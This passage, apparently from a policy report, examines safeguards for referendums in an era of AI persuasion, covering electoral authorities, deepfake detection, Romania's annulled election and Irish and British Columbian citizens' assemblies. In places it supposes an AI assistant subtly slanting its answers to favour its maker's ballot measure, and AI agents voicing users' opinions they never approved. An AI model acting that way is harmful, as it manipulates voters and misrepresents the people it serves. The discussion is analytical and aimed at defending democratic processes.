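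When a new statement appears after an agent has ranked the old ones, the platform temporarily places it in the middle of the agent's ranking. This keeps the calculation running, but it gives an absent person an opinion about a text that neither the person nor the agent has seen. If a user corrects the agent's notes, the correction affects future discussions but not past opinions.

Low and colleagues describe an earlier proposal to judge AI representatives by whether they lead to the same collective outcome as the people they represent would have. That standard is too weak for ratification, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out and give the right total while misrepresenting thousands of people. Even an agent that predicted its user perfectly would supply only a prediction of consent, and the user would miss the chance to learn from the discussion and change their mind.

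People who can't attend could still use such agents to follow a long debate and draft objections. An agent's opinion should count only after its user has read and approved that particular opinion, because otherwise the process is closer to simulating people's views than consulting them. This requirement gives up most of the scale that makes the idea attractive, since people's attention becomes the limit again.

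### Should the result bind anyone?

Revel and Pénigaud oppose making the results of AI mediation binding, even if the tools become much better. They argue that people can consent to a decision rule only if they understand it, and that a language model's processing is too opaque to understand. Nobody can hold the model morally responsible for a bad result either. If people believed the model knew better than they did, they could not confidently challenge it, which brings back Lafont's objection to blind deference. These are strong reasons against letting an AI-mediated consensus replace a vote, even if the consensus passes all five tests.

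Using the consensus as advice is easier to justify, as long as voters learn what kind of agreement it was. An official leaflet that says "citizens agreed on B" would leave out the 400 people who preferred A and could mislead voters about what everyone else thinks. The leaflet should give the numbers for both texts and say how the organisers chose the participants.

An AI-mediated consensus is probably most useful for setting the agenda, with some protection against whoever controls the draft. Both A and B would go to parliament or a citizens' assembly, and the farmers' union and other organisations could submit competing texts. Zaghouani warns against using these tools where participants have no real influence, because the exercise then extracts only the appearance of consent. Parliament should therefore have to publish its reasons if it drops or rewrites a text that participants endorsed.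 If it puts B on the ballot, voters can treat the 700 participants' support as a reason to read B carefully before deciding for themselves.

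## Who should guard the procedure, and with what powers?

Nearly every safeguard against manipulation needs somebody outside the government to run it. Someone has to hold the list of people who took part in an AI-mediated deliberation, check a citizens' assembly's briefing, and decide whether a rejected proposal has changed enough for a second vote. The usual candidate is an electoral authority, a public body independent of the government that runs or supervises elections and referendums. In a ratification vote where AI systems may be campaigning, it has six main jobs:

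1. Test the wording of the question.
2. Give voters neutral information about the proposal.
3. Register campaigners and the AI tools they use to address voters.
4. Detect coordinated fake accounts.
5. Correct false statements about the vote, or order others to correct them.
6. Certify the result, or ask a court to annul it.

Reviewing the question's wording matters even when nobody intends to mislead. Before the 2016 referendum on European Union membership, the UK government planned a yes-or-no question on whether the country should remain a member. The Electoral Commission advised that this wording could favour staying because it didn't mention leaving, and parliament adopted a choice between "remain" and "leave".

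### The Venice Commission's standards

The Venice Commission is a group of constitutional experts that advises the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Its *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022) sets out standards for referendums. The Commission began the revision after raising concerns in 2016 about several referendums, most of which were meant to concentrate power and weaken parliament's control.

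The Venice Commission wants an impartial body to approve the final question, provide official information, supervise the campaign, announce violations in real time and punish them. It should also be able to correct a misleading question before the vote, so that nobody has to void the result. At least four weeks should pass between calling a referendum and holding it. Authorities must not spend public money on campaigning.

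Each referendum question should cover only provisions that belong together, which stops a government from hiding an unpopular clause behind an unrelated popular one. But the rule doesn't apply to a total revision of a constitution, and the Venice Commission treats changing several chapters at once as a total revision, so a government could avoid the rule by proposing more changes.

These standards don't bind governments, and they predate ChatGPT. The provisions that come closest to addressing AI persuasion are that voters should be able to identify where campaign messages come from, and that internet companies should provide data on paid political advertising. Neither would do much about an AI assistant that slants its answers without anyone paying for it.

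### What the UK and Irish commissions can do

Before the May 2026 elections, the UK Electoral Commission began a pilot to detect deepfakes. Ball (2026) reports in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* that software analysed about three million posts and flagged 147. Staff judged ten quite misleading and referred them to social media companies or the police. These figures don't show how many deepfakes the software missed.

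The commission can ask a platform to remove a post but can't force it to. In January 2026 it was seeking legally enforceable takedown powers, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026). The police also have little law to enforce. *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026) describes a fake video in which the MP George Freeman appeared to join another party. The police said the video didn't meet the legal test for a crime.

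Vijay Rangarajan, chief executive of the UK's Electoral Commission, wants it to warn candidates within three hours of a deepfake's appearance, because that is about how long a post takes to go viral. Finding the deepfake's creator usually takes weeks or months. A referendum has no candidates to warn, and false claims are harder to settle. A candidate knows whether she has withdrawn from a race, but nobody can say with the same authority what an amendment would do. To issue similar warnings in a referendum, the commission would need a registered contact for each campaign and a legal summary of the proposal, written before the campaign starts.

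Ball reports that Rangarajan also told a panel at a party conference that the commission thinks it has detected "algorithmic bias" on social media during campaigns. In his example, a platform suddenly shows people more posts from neighbours with one political view and fewer from those with another, so users think their neighbours have changed their minds. He named no platform, and said UK law has no remedy for this. Without the platform's data, outsiders can't check the accusation and the commission may not be able to prove it.

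Ireland gave its electoral commission much stronger powers on paper. One part of the *Electoral Reform Act 2022* provides for investigations, compliance notices and access to information from platforms that carry political advertising, and another covers disinformation. *New election laws delayed after EU and social media giants object* (The Irish Times, 2023) reports that the government held back both parts after objections from the European Commission and social media companies. The disinformation powers weren't in force for any of the 2024 votes, including two referendums. The Journal (2025) reports that the European Commission threatened legal steps and that Irish officials had to redraft the law.

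In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news report showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing. It drew tens of thousands of views on Facebook before Meta removed it, according to The Irish Times' *AI-produced material online threatens to ‘erode the foundations of democratic life’* (2026). Connolly won anyway. In a referendum, a similar fake could announce that the government had dropped the proposal and cancelled the vote.

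Researchers from the European Digital Media Observatory flagged 117 posts to platforms around that election. The Irish Times' *Online platforms did not remove disinformation posts during 2025 presidential election* (2026) reports that the platforms removed or blocked all illegal content, but acted on only half of the AI-generated content and 13 of 85 posts marked as disinformation. Some of those 85 labels may be debatable, but the contrast suggests platforms respond much more reliably to a legal duty than to a request.

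An Irish parliamentary committee has since called for the commission to get new powers against AI interference, and for a rapid-response protocol with the media regulator and the national AI office (BNT's *В Ирландия предлагат забрана на умните очила заради тайното заснемане*).

### Banning AI content or correcting it

In January 2026 a cross-party group of Italian lawmakers proposed a much broader rule as an amendment to a decree on referendums. 9colonne reports that the amendment would ban the publication of AI-generated material throughout election and referendum campaigns. Italy's communications regulator would enforce the ban, and people who spread misleading AI material could go to prison for one to four years. It is unclear whether parliament adopted the amendment.

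Such a ban would cover a translated leaflet as well as a forged recording. It would also require the regulator to determine how each image was made. Full Fact's *From AI videos to dodgy bar charts* (2026) describes a photograph that the Scottish National Party had edited to make a billboard clearer. The photograph showed a real event, but the editing left distortions that made some people doubt it. Full Fact's biggest investigation of that campaign concerned misleading bar charts in ordinary leaflets, which a ban on AI wouldn't cover.

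Automatic enforcement would make more mistakes. If a detector wrongly flagged only one genuine post in a thousand, it would flag about 3,000 of the three million posts in the UK pilot. General-purpose chatbots are no substitute for a detector. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that most of those tested couldn't identify AI-generated media, even when they had made it.

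New South Wales chose a narrower law in March 2026. During election periods, it prohibits digital fakes of real people doing things they didn't do, and realistic AI images without a clear label (Biometric Update, *NSW criminalizes political deepfakes ahead of 2027 elections*, 2026). Even these offences drew objections that they could restrict political speech. They also have little effect on anonymous creators abroad, a problem the law firm RDJ raises about a similar Irish bill in *Ireland's Deepfake Bill* (2026).

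Brazil's Superior Electoral Court has gone further. Its rules for the 2026 election bar AI assistants from ranking candidates or making political recommendations, even when users ask, according to Marques in *AI and Elections*. A similar rule for referendums would stop an assistant from telling people to vote Yes, but not from giving a slanted explanation of the amendment, which may be more persuasive because it doesn't look like advice.

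AI assistants also make factual mistakes. Before the May 2026 Scottish election, the think tank Demos asked five free AI tools 75 questions and found false information in 34% of cases, including wrong election dates (Arab48's *روبوتات الذكاء الاصطناعي نشرت معلومات مضللة خلال الانتخابات الاسكتلندية* (2026)). In an accompanying survey, 20% of voters said they had used AI for election information. An authority could run such tests throughout a campaign and require companies to fix errors about the date, the question or who can vote.

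The authority should be much more careful with political claims. Rangarajan says it isn't the UK commission's role to settle disputes between candidates. In the emergency-powers referendum, the authority could correct the claim that the amendment removes parliament's right to end the powers, because anyone can check the text. It shouldn't rule on whether the government would abuse the powers. If it ruled on that, the government could use the authority to silence its opponents' main argument.

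### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu unexpectedly came first in the opening round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. Three days later, two other candidates asked the Constitutional Court to annul the round because of campaign-finance violations and deception of voters. The court ordered a full recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. On 4 December the authorities published declassified intelligence files. On 6 December, two days before the runoff, the court reversed itself and annulled the election.

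Romania Insider's *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic* describes the files as evidence of covert online campaigns, foreign interference and illegal financing in Georgescu's favour. The court annulled the election mainly because it found that opaque use of digital technology and AI had manipulated voters and given candidates unequal chances, and that undeclared money had helped pay for the campaign. It didn't claim that anyone had miscounted the ballots.

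Gabriel Elefteriu, of the think tank Council on Geostrategy, told Brussels Signal (2025) that the documents contained no concrete evidence of Russian interference and no credible link between Georgescu and Russia. The European Court of Human Rights rejected Georgescu's appeal, but this is only a weak endorsement, because the court hasn't applied its guarantee of free elections to presidential votes.

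The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) set out general standards and expressly declined to judge the facts of the Romanian case. Romania Insider concluded that the Romanian court's ruling breached most of those standards, and the Romanian human rights group APADOR-CH also read the report as a criticism of the ruling.

The Romanian ruling fits some of the standards poorly. A court should annul an election on its own initiative only in exceptional circumstances that the law clearly defines, but the Romanian court relied on a broad duty to ensure proper procedure. The people affected should have a chance to answer the evidence, and two days left little time for that. The Venice Commission also says a ruling must precisely identify the violations and the evidence, and can't rest on classified intelligence alone. Declassifying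 the files partly met that last requirement, but publishing an intelligence agency's conclusions doesn't let outsiders check how it reached them.

Romania held the election again in May 2025. The authorities barred Georgescu from running, and Nicușor Dan won.

### How much proof should void a vote?

The Venice Commission says a court must clearly establish that somebody broke the rules, but needs to show only that the violation may have changed the result, because requiring proof that it did would be too demanding. Norway and Romania appear to require that the violation more likely than not affected the result, while Germany's Constitutional Court requires a concrete and not entirely remote possibility that it did.

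Suppose the emergency-powers proposal passes with 51.5%. It would have failed without manipulation if *m*, the points that manipulation added, was at least 1.5. Suppose also that investigators can estimate *m* with a standard error of two points and have no other information about it:

| Best estimate of *m* | Chance that the proposal lacked an honest majority |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 31% |
| 1 point | 40% |
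| 2 points | 60% |
| 3 points | 77% |
| 5 points | 96% |

A court using a more-likely-than-not standard would void the vote at two points but not at one. A court using the German standard might void it at half a point.

In practice, nobody can estimate *m* this well. For example, a gap between the vote and a deliberative poll can come from genuine learning rather than manipulation. Investigators may do better by calculating the most that manipulation could have added. If platform records show that a fake recording reached 4% of voters, and the court assumes that it switched at most a net 15% of them, it added no more than 0.6 points and the result stands. If it reached 20%, the maximum is three points, which exceeds the margin. The law should fix the assumed rate before the vote, because a judge who set it afterwards could decide the outcome.

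This method makes the most heavily manipulated referendums the hardest to annul. If a government keeps its opponents off television and wins 90% of the vote, it clears 50% by 40 points, and no investigator could trace that many votes to particular violations. Courts therefore need a separate ground for annulling a referendum in which one side had no fair chance to campaign. The Venice Commission accepts that gross breaches of campaign rules can justify annulment even though their effect on votes is hard to quantify.

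To annul a result, a court must also find that a rule was broken. The Venice Commission finds it hard to see how the content of candidates' campaign messages could justify annulment, so the violation will usually concern money or transparency. If a chatbot openly campaigns for Yes with misleading but lawful arguments, a court has no grounds to annul the result, however many votes the chatbot wins.

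Opponents who expect to lose may also fake interference, for example by running an obvious network of bots in favour of the proposal and then asking a court to void the approval. The Venice Commission notes that it is hard to attribute online support to the campaign it helps. The Commission's rule that annulment must lead to a new vote limits what opponents can gain from this tactic, because they would still have to win that vote.

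Voiding a referendum usually does less damage than voiding an election. When Romania's presidential election was annulled, the outgoing president had to stay in office, whereas a country that annuls an approval of emergency powers keeps its existing law until the next vote. That is a reason to accept somewhat weaker proof that a violation affected the result, though not weaker proof that the violation occurred.

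### When an AI company sponsors the measure

In December 2025 OpenAI proposed a California ballot initiative on safety controls for AI companion chatbots, with particular attention to children. It needed 546,651 signatures to reach the November 2026 ballot (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare 2025, *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy*). Common Sense Media had filed a rival initiative in October. It is unclear what became of OpenAI's measure, but electoral authorities will probably again face the problem of a company that can sponsor a proposal and also run the assistant that voters ask about it.

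California's rules would make a small slant in an assistant's answers valuable to a company with a measure on the ballot. If two conflicting measures both pass, the one with more votes becomes law. Suppose the rival measure has 57% support and the company's has 55%. The company's measure wins if the assistant adds slightly more than one point to its support and takes the same amount from the rival's. Sponsors can also withdraw an initiative before the election if legislators offer a compromise, so a company could gain from a measure that never reaches a vote.

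An authority should require any AI company that funds a side to register as a campaigner. The company's assistant would then have to disclose the company's interest whenever someone asked about the measure. This could help, since Klaus and colleagues report that California voters who are unsure about an initiative often look at who supports it. Independent testers could put the same questions to the company's assistant and its competitors' assistants throughout the campaign. They would need access to the version the public uses, because the company could otherwise give them a more balanced one.

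### Who appoints the authority?

A government that wants more power may also appoint the people who supervise the vote. The Venice Commission recommends that the supervising body include at least one judge or independent legal expert, and says that whoever appoints members must not be able to dismiss them at will. Changes to the rules on the body's composition should take effect no sooner than a year after their adoption, so that a government can't pack it just before a referendum.

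Cross-party appointment helps only with the right voting rule. Suppose the government appoints five of an authority's nine members and the opposition appoints four. If five votes are enough, the government's members can approve a loaded question alone. The Venice Commission prefers decisions by consensus or a qualified majority. If six votes are needed, at least one opposition member has to agree, but the four opposition members can also block a fair question.

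The law therefore has to specify what happens when the authority's members deadlock. A court could choose between two proposed wordings of the question. If the members can't agree on a correction, the authority could publish the relevant legal text without comment. If they can't agree on whether to seek annulment, voters and campaigners should still be able to go to court themselves.

Court review also protects campaigners from an overzealous authority, but it takes time. The Venice Commission recommends three to five days for filing an electoral appeal and the same for deciding it, far longer than the three hours it takes a deepfake to spread. Ireland's commission worried that it might have to apply to the High Court to get content removed or corrected, according to The Irish Times' *Elections watchdog casts doubt on its ability to police online content* (2024). One solution is to let the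 authority publish its own correction immediately and require platforms to show it to everyone who saw the false post, while leaving forced removal to a judge. A mistaken correction is easier to undo than a mistaken removal, because the original post stays up and voters can compare the two.

Outside observers are useful if the government controls both the authority and the courts. The Venice Commission wants national and international observers to assess the ballot question and the campaign as well as the count. They can't void a result, but the government doesn't appoint them and can't easily make them approve a bad vote. A right to enter polling stations doesn't give them the data they would need from platforms and AI companies to judge a campaign that takes place partly in private conversations with chatbots.

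## What happens when the safeguards are combined?

An electoral authority usually has to run several safeguards at once, which can weaken one another. British Columbia and Ireland have both put proposals from citizens' assemblies to a public vote. These votes show how an assembly, a threshold, an information campaign and a second vote interact, although most took place before ChatGPT existed.

### British Columbia: when 57.69% wasn't enough

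In 2004 a 160-member citizens' assembly reviewed British Columbia's voting system. ACE Project reports that members voted 146 to 7 for the single transferable vote (STV), under which voters rank candidates and each district elects several of them. The government put STV to a referendum in May 2005. For the result to bind the government, STV needed 60% of the valid votes and a majority in at least 48 of the 79 districts. Elections BC's *Chief Electoral Officer Announces Results of the Referendum on Electoral Reform* (2005) reports that STV won majorities in 77 districts but only 57.69% of the valid votes, so the proposal failed.

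Most voters knew little about it. *The 2005 and 2009 Referenda on Voting System Change in British Columbia* (Pilon, 2010) reports that the province spent $5.5 million on the assembly but only $800,000 on telling people about the referendum. Days before the vote, 66% of people in one poll said they knew little or nothing about STV. Estimates of how many had heard of the assembly vary. Lang (2007) mentions advance polls that put the share at a third. *Dr. Fred Cutler* (2009), a set of notes on a talk by the political scientist, puts it at about half in January 2005 and only slightly higher by the vote.

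People who learned about STV were more likely to support it, but many other Yes voters seem to have supported it because they trusted the assembly. According to the notes on Cutler's talk, knowing that members "wanted what's best for BC" raised the Yes vote by 22.8%, while knowing that they had become experts raised it by 7.6%. These figures are only a rough guide, because a supporter of the reform wrote the notes and people who already liked STV may have thought better of the assembly because of it.

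The government then announced a second vote on STV for May 2009. This time it published a map of the proposed districts and gave each side $500,000 to campaign. British Columbia's process now combined an assembly, a funded debate, a four-year wait, a second vote and a supermajority requirement, and support for STV fell to 39%.

Better information can't explain the fall, because voters knew hardly more about STV than they had in 2005. Pilon thinks party politics mattered more. Two lopsided elections had left many supporters of the main parties unsure in 2005 whether the old system suited them, but by 2009 party competition looked normal again. The government had also changed the ballot from a Yes or No vote on a system that the assembly had "recommended" to a choice between "the existing system" and one that the assembly had merely "proposed".

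Pilon sees the thresholds and the small information budget as signs that politicians manipulated the process. Other scholars he cites deny that the government designed these measures to defeat the reform. Either way, the second vote was a poor check on the first, because the question, the campaigns and the political situation had all changed. A law that requires a confirming vote should require the same question on both ballots.

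### Ireland: the same route, opposite results

In 1983 Irish voters approved a constitutional clause that protected the right to life of the unborn. A citizens' assembly later recommended changing it, and 64% of members favoured access to abortion without restriction. According to Glennon (2024), in *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland*, a parliamentary committee then broadly endorsed the assembly's detailed plan for a new law, and the government promised to legislate along those lines if voters agreed to change the constitution. In May 2018, 66.4% voted for the change. Ipsos MRBI's *Eighth Amendment Referendum* (2018) puts turnout at 64%.

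The next assembly, on gender equality, had 99 citizens and met mostly online during the pandemic. One of its 45 recommendations was to replace a clause about women's place in the home with a duty on the state to take reasonable measures to support care at home and in the wider community. The government instead proposed that the state "strive to support" care within families. A second amendment would have extended the constitution's definition of the family to "other durable relationships", without any draft law to explain the phrase. In March 2024, 67.69% of voters rejected the family amendment and 73.93% rejected the care amendment, according to RTÉ (2024).

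| | Abortion, 2018 | Family and care, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly's task | One main issue | Gender equality in general |
| Government's text | Followed the assembly's plan | Weakened its wording on care |
| Legal effect | Government published its plans | Largely unexplained |
| Voters' understanding | Close to 90% felt they understood the issues | 37% rated their understanding at 8 or more out of 10 |
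| Turnout | 64% | 44% |

The figures for understanding come from differently worded surveys, but the gap is large. Ireland's electoral commission, Coimisiún Toghcháin, reported in its *Report on the Referendums on Family and Care* (2024) that 38% of those who voted No to the family amendment did so mainly because "durable relationships" was poorly defined. In Ipsos B&A's *Family & Care Referendums Voter Survey* (2024), no single reason reached 30%, but unclear wording and lack of information were again among the most common reasons. It didn't help that many supporters, as Gallagher (2024) writes in *Post referendum reflections*, made it plain that they disliked the wording themselves.

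The assemblies' influence on voters is harder to judge. Suiter found in *Lessons from Ireland's recent referendums* that people familiar with the assemblies voted differently from those who weren't. But people who follow politics closely are more likely to have heard of an assembly, and they may differ in other ways too. In RTÉ's 2018 exit poll, 75% of voters said they had always known how they would vote, and only 1% said they had decided after the assembly. The assembly probably mattered more for producing a clear proposal than for changing minds.

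About 47% of voters in the 2024 exit survey correctly said that an assembly on gender equality had taken place, although some probably guessed, because the question was true-or-false. Reidy and Suiter conclude in *Devil in the detail* that knowing about the assembly made people more likely to vote Yes, but that too few knew about it to make much difference. The assembly also hadn't written the text put to voters, so the text might have failed even if the assembly had been well known.

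### The emergency-powers proposal, step by step

Suppose the emergency-powers proposal, which has 47% support without manipulation, goes through a full sequence of safeguards. An assembly drafts the question, an official debate presents both sides, and voters decide by simple majority. After a waiting period, they vote again on the same question.

The government would like to combine the longer powers with a popular flood-compensation fund, but the assembly gives each its own question, so the government can't use the fund's popularity to pass the powers. The months of drafting also rule out a snap vote. However, the assembly can't stop deepfakes or persuasive chatbots, and the government may rewrite the assembly's text afterwards, as Ireland's government did. The official leaflet should therefore print the assembly's wording next to any changes.

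The debate helps a poorly funded No campaign and could reach a large audience, since 62% of voters in the Irish exit survey said they had read the electoral commission's booklet. Suppose the debate reaches the same share and removes half the effect of manipulation among those readers. An attack that would have added 4.5 points now adds:

4.5 × (1 − 0.62 × 0.5) ≈ 3.1 points

The proposal still passes with 50.1%. A slightly better debate would have stopped it, but both inputs are optimistic. Some people who say they have read a booklet have only glanced at it, and British Columbia sent a brochure to every household in 2005 with little visible effect.

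The first vote does expose a fabricated consensus. If fake accounts had made it seem that 80% of people supported the proposal, a result of 50.1% would show that this was false, and opponents who hadn't voted would know that their votes could matter next time.

The waiting period gives investigators time to look for manipulation. If the attacker stops campaigning and the effect fades to 40% of its original size after a month, support falls to about 48.2% and the proposal fails at the second vote. If the attacker restores the effect just before that vote, the proposal passes again with 50.1%.

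A persistent attacker can therefore get through the whole sequence of safeguards. The sequence works best against a loaded question, a last-minute fake or a campaign that the attacker can't repeat.

### How safeguards get in each other's way

Waiting also weakens the effects of other safeguards. Ireland's gender equality assembly finished in April 2021, nearly three years before the vote, and reporters in British Columbia paid less attention to the work of the province's assembly in 2009 than in 2005. An attacker can renew a campaign during the wait, when the assembly has disbanded and can no longer update its advice. Organisers could bring the members back shortly before the second vote to update their statement and answer any new claims.

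An assembly's endorsement can become a target for attackers. Suppose half the voters know what the assembly recommends, and its endorsement raises the Yes share among them by ten points. The endorsement then adds five points overall, more than the chatbots in the running example added by reaching 30% of the electorate. If 70 of the assembly's 150 members already support the proposal, an attacker needs to persuade only six more to win the endorsement. The people who recruit the members are another target. Equality by Lot's *Irish citizen assembly process terminates in rejection by referendum* (2024) recounts that in 2018 a recruiter faced suspension for picking people through personal contacts.

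The assembly could draft the question without recommending an answer, but busy voters would lose a useful guide. Alternatively, it could endorse a proposal only if three-quarters of its members agree. The attacker would then need 43 more members instead of six. British Columbia's assembly would have met this standard easily, while the 64% vote in Ireland's abortion assembly would have fallen short.

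A high threshold would help against the persistent attacker, because 50.1% is well short of 60%. But if both votes require 60%, an attacker who wants to block a proposal with 62% honest support gets two chances to remove just over two points. Using the 60% threshold only at the first vote leaves one such chance. The second vote can then use a simple majority, since its purpose is to check that people haven't changed their minds.

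More generally, an attacker who wants approval has to win at every step that can stop the proposal, while one who wants refusal has to win only once. If a popular proposal has a 90% chance of surviving each of five independent steps, its chance of surviving all five is 59%. Real steps aren't independent, so the true figure would be higher, but it still makes sense to let as few steps as possible block a proposal. In the emergency-powers sequence, only the two votes should be able to block it. If the assembly misses its deadline, for example, the electoral authority could write the question instead.

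### When a heavy procedure is worth it

A heavy procedure prevents some false approvals at the cost of more false rejections. Suppose a country votes on 100 proposals, half of which would win an honest majority. The figures below are invented to show how the comparison works:

| Procedure | False approvals | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Light: one vote by simple majority | 10 | 3 |
| Heavy: the full sequence with a 60% threshold at the first vote | 3 | 13 |

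The heavy procedure prevents seven false approvals but causes ten more false rejections. If voters can correct either kind of mistake after two years, both kinds probably do similar amounts of harm, and the light procedure is better. If a false approval lasts thirty years while a rejected proposal can return after two, each false approval may do fifteen times as much harm as a false rejection, and the heavy procedure is clearly better.

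A legal right to repeal a decision doesn't make it reversible in practice. A simple majority of Irish voters could have repealed the 1983 abortion clause, but they had to wait for parliament to put an amendment to them. Suiter reports that successive governments were reluctant to hold another vote on abortion, and the clause lasted 35 years.

A better test is whether a majority that had changed its mind could still undo the decision, and whether undoing it would restore most of what people had lost. Emergency powers that let a government postpone elections fail the first part of this test. Giving up territory usually fails both. A new voting system is harder to classify, because people who win office under it will have a reason to keep it.

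Refusals can be irreversible too. If a neighbouring state's offer of a peace treaty expires in six months, a year-long ratification procedure amounts to rejecting it. A country in that position may have to accept a lighter procedure and put its effort into the official debate.

A government will be tempted to call its proposal reversible so it can use the light procedure. The constitution should therefore list the subjects that always need the heavy procedure, such as election dates, the powers of the courts and the rules for amending the constitution. A court could decide doubtful cases before the campaign begins.

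### Letting a decision expire, or making it easy to repeal

A country can limit how long a mistaken approval lasts instead of making approval harder. If the longer emergency powers expire after two years, an attacker who wins one vote by deception has to win another to keep them. The government can't simply wait for people to lose interest, because the powers end if nobody renews them.

The weak point is the renewal vote. A government that already holds the powers may use them to restrict its opponents' campaign, or claim that the country can't cope without them. One remedy is to let the powers lapse for three months before any vote on renewal. Voters could then see how the country managed without the powers, and the government would have to campaign without them. If a flood came during those months, the ordinary thirty-day powers would still be available.

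Expiry dates suit powers better than rights. If a religious minority's constitutional protection expired every five years, the minority would have to win a national campaign each time to keep it, and a single loss would end it.

Easy repeal leaves the work to the people who want change. Egger and Magni-Berton describe the suspensive referendum, which lets citizens halt a law parliament has passed and force a vote on it if they collect enough signatures. It usually covers ordinary laws, but in Liechtenstein it can also cover constitutional amendments. A similar right after ratification would let citizens demand a repeal vote without waiting for the government, something Irish voters couldn't do.

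AI could make such petitions much easier to organise, since chatbots raised signing rates in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. A company that disliked a new data-protection amendment could keep forcing repeal votes until it won one. Checking signatures would keep out fake signatories, and allowing only one repeal vote on the same amendment every few years would restrain a persistent campaign.

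An expiry date seems safer than a right of repeal for emergency powers, because opponents may struggle to collect signatures while the government is using those powers. For most other amendments, a single honest campaign and a workable right of repeal may protect voters better than a long series of votes. Neither an expiry date nor repeal helps much if the damage happens at once, as when a government uses a new amendment to dismiss every judge on the constitutional court.
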